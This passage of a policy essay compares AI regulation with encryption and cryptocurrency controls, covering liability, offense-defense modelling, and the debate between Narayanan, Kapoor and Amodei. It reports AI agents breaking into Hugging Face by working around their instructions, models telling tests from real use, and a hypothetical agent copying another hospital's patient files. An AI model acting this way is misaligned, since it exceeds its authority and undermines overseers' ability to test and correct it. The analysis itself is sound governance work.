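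Criminal law works poorly when nobody meant to do anything wrong. US hacking law generally requires a person to intend the unauthorised access, as Robert Morris did, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Negligence law doesn't require intent, but a victim must still show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Most US courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which many victims of a large cyberattack would suffer. If someone ran an open-weight model on a private server, there may be no record connecting the model to the harm.

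Liability also comes after the harm. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company careful beforehand, but only if the company could pay. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell treated this inability to pay as one of the main reasons to set safety rules in advance. Suppose a precaution reduces the probability of a harm *H* by Δ*p*. Society gains Δ*p* × *H* on average, but a company with assets *A* expects to save only

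Δ*p* × min(*H*, *A*),

because it can't lose more than it has. If a precaution costs $300 million and lowers the risk of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it is worth $500 million to society. To a company with $20 billion in assets, it is worth only $100 million. A purely self-interested company would skip it, even if it were certain to lose every lawsuit.

This argument is strongest for the largest harms and the smallest developers. Google could pay a $1 billion judgment, but a judgment that size might bankrupt a company with $500 million in revenue. Shavell also gave a reason to prefer liability: companies often know more about their own risks than regulators do. That is surely true of AI developers, though the state laws reduce this advantage by making them disclose some of what they know.

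Legislators could strengthen liability without controlling the release of AI models. Since 1957, US law has made operators of nuclear power plants carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, in return for a limit on what they owe. A similar law for AI would need insurers willing to price coverage with almost no past claims to guide them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. This would make developers pay for catastrophic risks while they still can, although courts would have to estimate how bad each accident might have been.

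Congress is considering rules that apply before any harm occurs, but by the end of November 2026 it had not passed a law overriding state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, uses the same threshold of 10^26 and would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

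*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in the Senate that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. None of the three state laws gives officials the power to block models. If federal officials used it to stop a developer from publishing weights, the developer could object, as Daniel Bernstein did, that the government was requiring permission to publish.

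## Which proposed differences hold up

A law that lets officials block AI models needs a justification that would not apply equally to ciphers and smart contracts. Supporters of such laws have proposed several differences between AI and earlier software. The table compares five kinds of technology on the six questions about risk and control.

| Question | Encryption | Cryptocurrency | Open-weight models | Hosted frontier models | AI agents |
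|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it add to a harm? | Secrecy | Payment without a bank | Skill, some months behind the frontier | The most skill, limited by safeguards | Skill, and the work itself |
| Does harm need a wrongdoer? | Usually | Usually | Usually, if the model only answers questions | Usually, if the model only answers questions | No |
| Can the maker specify its behaviour? | Yes, apart from errors | Yes, apart from errors | No | No | No |
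| What serious harm has occurred, and can anyone undo it? | Blocked investigations; nobody can recall copies | Thefts of up to $1.5 billion; victims rarely recover the money | Fake sexual images of real people; nobody can recall the weights | Help with cyberattacks; the provider can withdraw the model | Break-ins at several organisations; the operator can stop the agent but not undo the theft |
| Is there a control point? | Companies that store data or run a service | Exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Commercial hosts, but none for private use | The provider | Whoever runs the agent |
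| Does it favour attack or defence? | Mostly defence | Neither, though it makes extortion pay | Depends on how fast defenders repair flaws | The same, with a head start for chosen defenders | The same |

The last three columns overlap because an agent can run on a hosted or open-weight model. AI differs most clearly from encryption and cryptocurrency in what it adds to a harm and in whether its maker can specify its behaviour. On wrongdoers and control points, AI systems differ from one another as much as they differ from those two technologies.

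### Behaviour that developers discover by testing

A cipher has a published definition, so a programmer can check whether a program follows it. Researchers have even proved mathematically that some encryption code follows its definition. Nobody can check a large AI model this way, because nobody has written a full definition of what it should do. Its developer has to rely on tests, which cover a tiny share of the requests users will make. Testing has also become less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped guide, warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release.

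Ordinary software surprises its makers too. The Heartbleed flaw sat in OpenSSL's public code for about two years before anyone reported it, and any investor in The DAO could have read the two steps in its code that let somebody drain the fund. Sometimes the surprise comes from several programs interacting. On 6 May 2010, a fund used a program to sell $4.1 billion of contracts on a US share index. The program set its pace by trading volume, without regard to price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Economists still dispute how much each factor mattered in this "Flash Crash", but the programs seem to have run as written.

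An AI model can learn in training to behave differently during a test without anyone deciding that it should. Earlier software has also behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only while it lasted. But Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, and prosecutors could charge them for it.

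Ordinary programs can also surprise their makers, but engineers can usually trace a failure to particular code. Nobody can yet do that reliably with a large model's weights, so this narrower difference holds up.

This is true of every trained model, including simple ones. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital program meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

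The difference is therefore real, but it does not show that a system is dangerous, since it also applies to a model that recommends shoes. It supports a duty to test systems in proportion to the damage they could do.

### Differences that hold only for some AI systems

Harm that nobody intended is mainly a problem with AI agents. Knight Capital's servers also did damage that nobody intended, but unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not look for ways around their instructions. A chatbot can't do this kind of damage as long as its answers have no effect until a person acts on them.

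A rule based on this difference should depend on which tools a system can use and how closely people supervise it. Training compute is a poor substitute for these criteria, because an unsupervised modest model with a company's administrator passwords could do more damage than a frontier model that can only write text.

Some AI systems are also easier to control than others. A hosted frontier model is easier to control than PGP was, as the June 2026 order showed, but published weights are just as hard to recall. Rules for hosted models are therefore easier to enforce, but that doesn't make them more necessary. Governments may also be tempted to regulate the systems they can easily control while people switch to the others.

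### Skill, scale and speed

AI can teach its user a skill or do the work, whereas encryption hides information and cryptocurrency transfers money. That contrast is sound, but criminals could already buy software that supplied skills they lacked. In 2010 a Russian programmer began renting out Blackhole, an exploit kit, for about $1,500 a year. A customer who knew nothing about browser flaws could install it on a web server, and it would check each visitor's software and choose an attack that worked against that version.

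Blackhole contained only attacks that its author had collected, but software that finds new flaws is also old. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which make it crash. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), calls fuzzers and similar tools "superhuman" at finding flaws and notes that they have been free for years. In a 2016 contest held by DARPA, a US defence research agency, seven computer systems found flaws, wrote attacks and repaired software without human help. They worked on a simplified operating system, and none used a large language model.

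AI adds breadth. Blackhole could not explain to its customers why an attack had failed or draft a ransom note in Portuguese. A single AI model can help with both, and with chemistry. But breadth is a matter of degree. The amount of help also varies, from working attacks on Firefox to the modest assistance that novices received in the Boston trial.

The claim that AI could do far more harm than earlier software is also about degree, and the evidence for it is mostly forecasts. Conventional programmers wrote NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage, far more than any of the agent incidents of 2026. Vermeer observed in 2024, before agents had broken into real companies, that warnings of nuclear war described definite scenarios, with hundreds or thousands of warheads, while accounts of AI catastrophe lacked that detail. The break-ins show how an agent can exceed its instructions, but not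 how one could kill thousands of people. The forecasts may still be right, and it would be foolish to wait for a catastrophe to confirm them, but supporters of special rules have to argue separately for the size of the danger.

The speed of AI progress has a precedent in the controls on fast computers, where the performance limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. Open-weight models now catch up with hosted ones within months, which is faster but similar in kind.

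### The balance between attack and defence

Encryption mostly protects people, although ransomware gangs use it against their victims. An AI model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so its effect depends largely on who uses it first and what they do next.

Suppose attackers and defenders search a program independently, and each side has a probability *p* of finding any particular flaw. If defenders repair every flaw they find before anyone can exploit it, the chance that attackers know of a given flaw and can still use it is

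*p*(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 10%, this is 9%. If better tools raise *p* to 50%, this rises to 25%, but if they raise *p* to 90%, it falls back to 9%. Improving the tools therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found the same pattern with more detailed models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019).

A repair protects only the people who install it. If a proportion *s* of computers receive it, the chance that attackers can use the flaw against a randomly chosen computer is

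*p*(1 − *sp*).

| Chance of finding a flaw (*p*) | Everyone installs repairs (*s* = 1) | Half install them (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 49.5% |

If only half of computers get patched, attackers keep gaining no matter how good the tools become. The same AI model can therefore make a browser safer and a hospital less safe. The formula is crude, partly because both sides may use the same model and find the same flaws. Whoever searches first then has the advantage, which is the best argument for giving defenders early access.

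Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often favours defenders over attackers in cybersecurity. Defenders can examine their own systems more deeply than outsiders can, and Google has already added language models to its fuzzing tools. But they accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also recall that internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops. Bengio and colleagues' review leaves it uncertain which side AI helps more overall, according to the summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

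Defence is harder in biology than in software, because there is no equivalent of a software update for the human body. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and that a catastrophe could be much worse. Kapoor and Narayanan point to obstacles that a model does not remove, such as the need for materials, equipment and practical experience. The balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends on the field and on how well potential victims can defend themselves, so a rule that suits cyberattacks may not suit biological weapons.

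### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, meaning that it is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. They class electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

They argue that the main defences against misuse should be at the point where an attack takes effect, because a model often can't tell what its answer is for. A criminal who wants an employee's password might use AI to search social media, choose a target and write a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the email could equally be an advertisement. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers, so email filters, secure browsers and staff training are better protection. This is a strong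 argument against relying on refusals, but a weaker one against monitoring by a company that hosts the model, which can compare thousands of requests from the same account.

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose what they call nonproliferation, or attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that knowledge of how to build models is already widespread and that training is getting cheaper. Limiting businesses to a few approved models would also mean that a flaw in one affects many of them at once, and a single leak can defeat a defence that relies on secrecy. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from attacks, whatever their source.

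Their later essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unexpected abilities make it unlike earlier technologies and justify extraordinary government action. The essay describes three features of such action:

1. It restricts activity because of harm that somebody anticipates, not harm that has occurred.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
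3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers.

The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs. The June 2026 order, which came a month after the essay appeared, had all three: it aimed to prevent future attacks, restricted Anthropic and its customers instead of the attackers, and was issued as a private letter. California's SB 53 also aims to prevent future harm and puts duties on developers, but a legislature passed it and it does not block any release.

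Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a warning, and credit court rulings and executive action with ending controls on it. The courts deserve less credit than the executive, because no appellate ruling against the controls survived. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a 1995 US Senate bill that would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. Requiring knowledge makes sense for someone who sends instructions to a bomber, but an AI developer seldom knows what a particular user plans to do.

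The events of July 2026 count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In 2025 they called catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions and causes a catastrophe, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the question. They expected organisations to notice a system that pursued its goal too literally while it was still doing minor tasks, and to shut it down. They also thought that agents trained to maximise a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended situations. OpenAI's agents were effective enough to break into Hugging Face, after staff had seen a warning and let the test continue.

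The breach was far from a catastrophe, however, and the remedies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as monitoring and limits on each system's access, could well have prevented it. But it happened during a developer's own tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI's risks to come mainly from deployment. A policy that follows their advice to focus on how people use AI would also need to cover use by the developer.

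### The case for special treatment

Amodei argued the opposite in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered it on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's order to his company. He writes that many people used to see AI as a mundane technology, "similar perhaps to the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency". He thinks the hacking ability of Mythos Preview proved them wrong, and that dangers from biology and autonomous AI may soon follow.

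He bases his proposal on the regulation of cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their weights and report serious incidents.

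Amodei concedes that rules written earlier would probably have been poorly targeted. He cites Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work. That is a good reason to keep the list of risks short and revise it. Anthropic could also gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive, although it would have to obey them too.

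David Sacks, the former White House adviser, replied in August. He predicted that models would wait in "long queues" for approval, while China would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). The DMV is the state office that issues driving licences in America, and is known for slow service. The delay could do harm if defenders needed the new model. But plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, according to Fortune's headline, and Amodei's proposal would cover only the largest models.

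The comparison with aircraft works better for hosted models than for open ones. An aviation authority can ground every aircraft of a faulty type, including foreign ones in its airspace, but it could not withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Blocking releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach either, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Of Amodei's proposals, the rules on security and incident reports come closest to addressing the problem, but his list would also need a rule on how developers test their models.

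Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict researchers' travel. Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to demand more power each time AI abilities improve unless someone sets a limit in advance. Amodei partly answers this by naming four risks, but he also says the most powerful systems may one day need stricter rules, as nuclear materials do.

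*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a more radical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself in a loop, making today's judgments about what it cannot do irrelevant. If the forecast is right, this would be a difference in kind, since no cipher has been able to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect AI's part in AI research to grow gradually. Amodei reports that models already write most of the code at major AI companies, which is compatible with either forecast.

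The two sides disagree less about present evidence than about what to do with it. Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report does not recommend specific policies, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Both camps support transparency and incident reporting. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the report also gives resilience a critical role.

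The two sides disagree about measures that would help if one side is right but do harm if the other is. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend releasing open models but admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. LawAI, a legal research group, similarly argues for keeping options open by building the government's ability to respond before anyone knows which forecast is right.

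### When each model of governance fits

Vermeer compares AI with four earlier technologies and offers advice for three situations. If AI poses serious risks, needs great resources and depends on physical items that governments can monitor, he suggests borrowing from nuclear governance, perhaps including an international agency. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to build, he warns against copying the encryption controls and prefers the approach scientists took to genetic engineering.

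In the 1970s, biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed that the work could resume under restrictions. Vermeer attributes this success to a small community that agreed on a narrow technical risk. Human gene editing, a larger and more divided field, was less successful at restraining its members. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about his work but had not stopped him. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, but developers ignored it, including some who had signed it.

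Professional norms could discourage a university from publishing a dangerous model, but they would not deter a ransomware gang. Genetic engineering also involved physical materials that authorities could control, as Vermeer acknowledges, while an open-weight model does not. Control of physical steps, such as screening DNA orders, is therefore the part of the precedent that transfers best.

Vermeer presents his three situations as possible futures, but by 2026 all three existed at once. Training a frontier model fit the first, a shoe recommender fit the second, and a capable open-weight model came close to the third, since anyone with a server could run it without building it. An ability can move from the first situation to the third within months as open models catch up with hosted ones, so a rule for hosted models can work well and still need replacing within a year.

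### One crime and four technologies

Suppose a gang breaks into a hospital's network, encrypts the patient records and demands $2 million in ether. The gang plans the crime on an encrypted messenger and uses an open-weight model to write the attack code. It also rents a hosted agent under a false name to search the hospital's network, and sends the ransom through a mixer like Tornado Cash.

The messenger gives the gang only secrecy. It works as its makers specified, and the hospital's doctors may use it too, so a deliberate weakness would also expose them. The company behind it can't read the messages but may hold a few records. In 2016, a US grand jury demanded data from the messaging service Signal, which could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected. A suitable approach is to get a warrant for whatever the company has and prosecute the gang under ordinary criminal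 law. Requiring a licence for the software would do little to hinder the gang.

The mixer hides where the money came from. The gang will probably still need an exchange to spend its $2 million, so the most useful rule is one requiring exchanges to ask customers about coins from a mixer and report suspicious answers. The same duties can apply to anyone who runs a mixer that holds customers' coins.

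The open-weight model gives the gang skill. The best time for a rule was before the model's release, when an independent tester could have measured how much it added to existing attack tools. If it added a lot, a law like the one in *Corley* could define that ability and forbid the release of models that have it, though the law could not bind a developer abroad. Once the gang has its own copy, the hospital has to rely on installing software updates promptly and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach.

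The provider of a hosted agent is in a much better position to prevent the attack. The provider can check the identity of customers who want to probe networks, notice that this customer doesn't have the hospital's permission, and stop the agent partway through. A legislature could require providers to do all three and to report promptly to the victim.

In another version of this case, there is no gang. The hospital hires a security company to test its network, and the company's agent follows a connection into a second hospital and copies patient files. The messenger and the mixer are not involved, and there is no one to prosecute for an intentional break-in. A suitable rule would require the security company to limit and supervise the agent's access, and the developer to test how the model behaves when its task proves impossible. Both should have to keep records of the agent's actions, because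 without them the second hospital could not show whose carelessness let the agent in.
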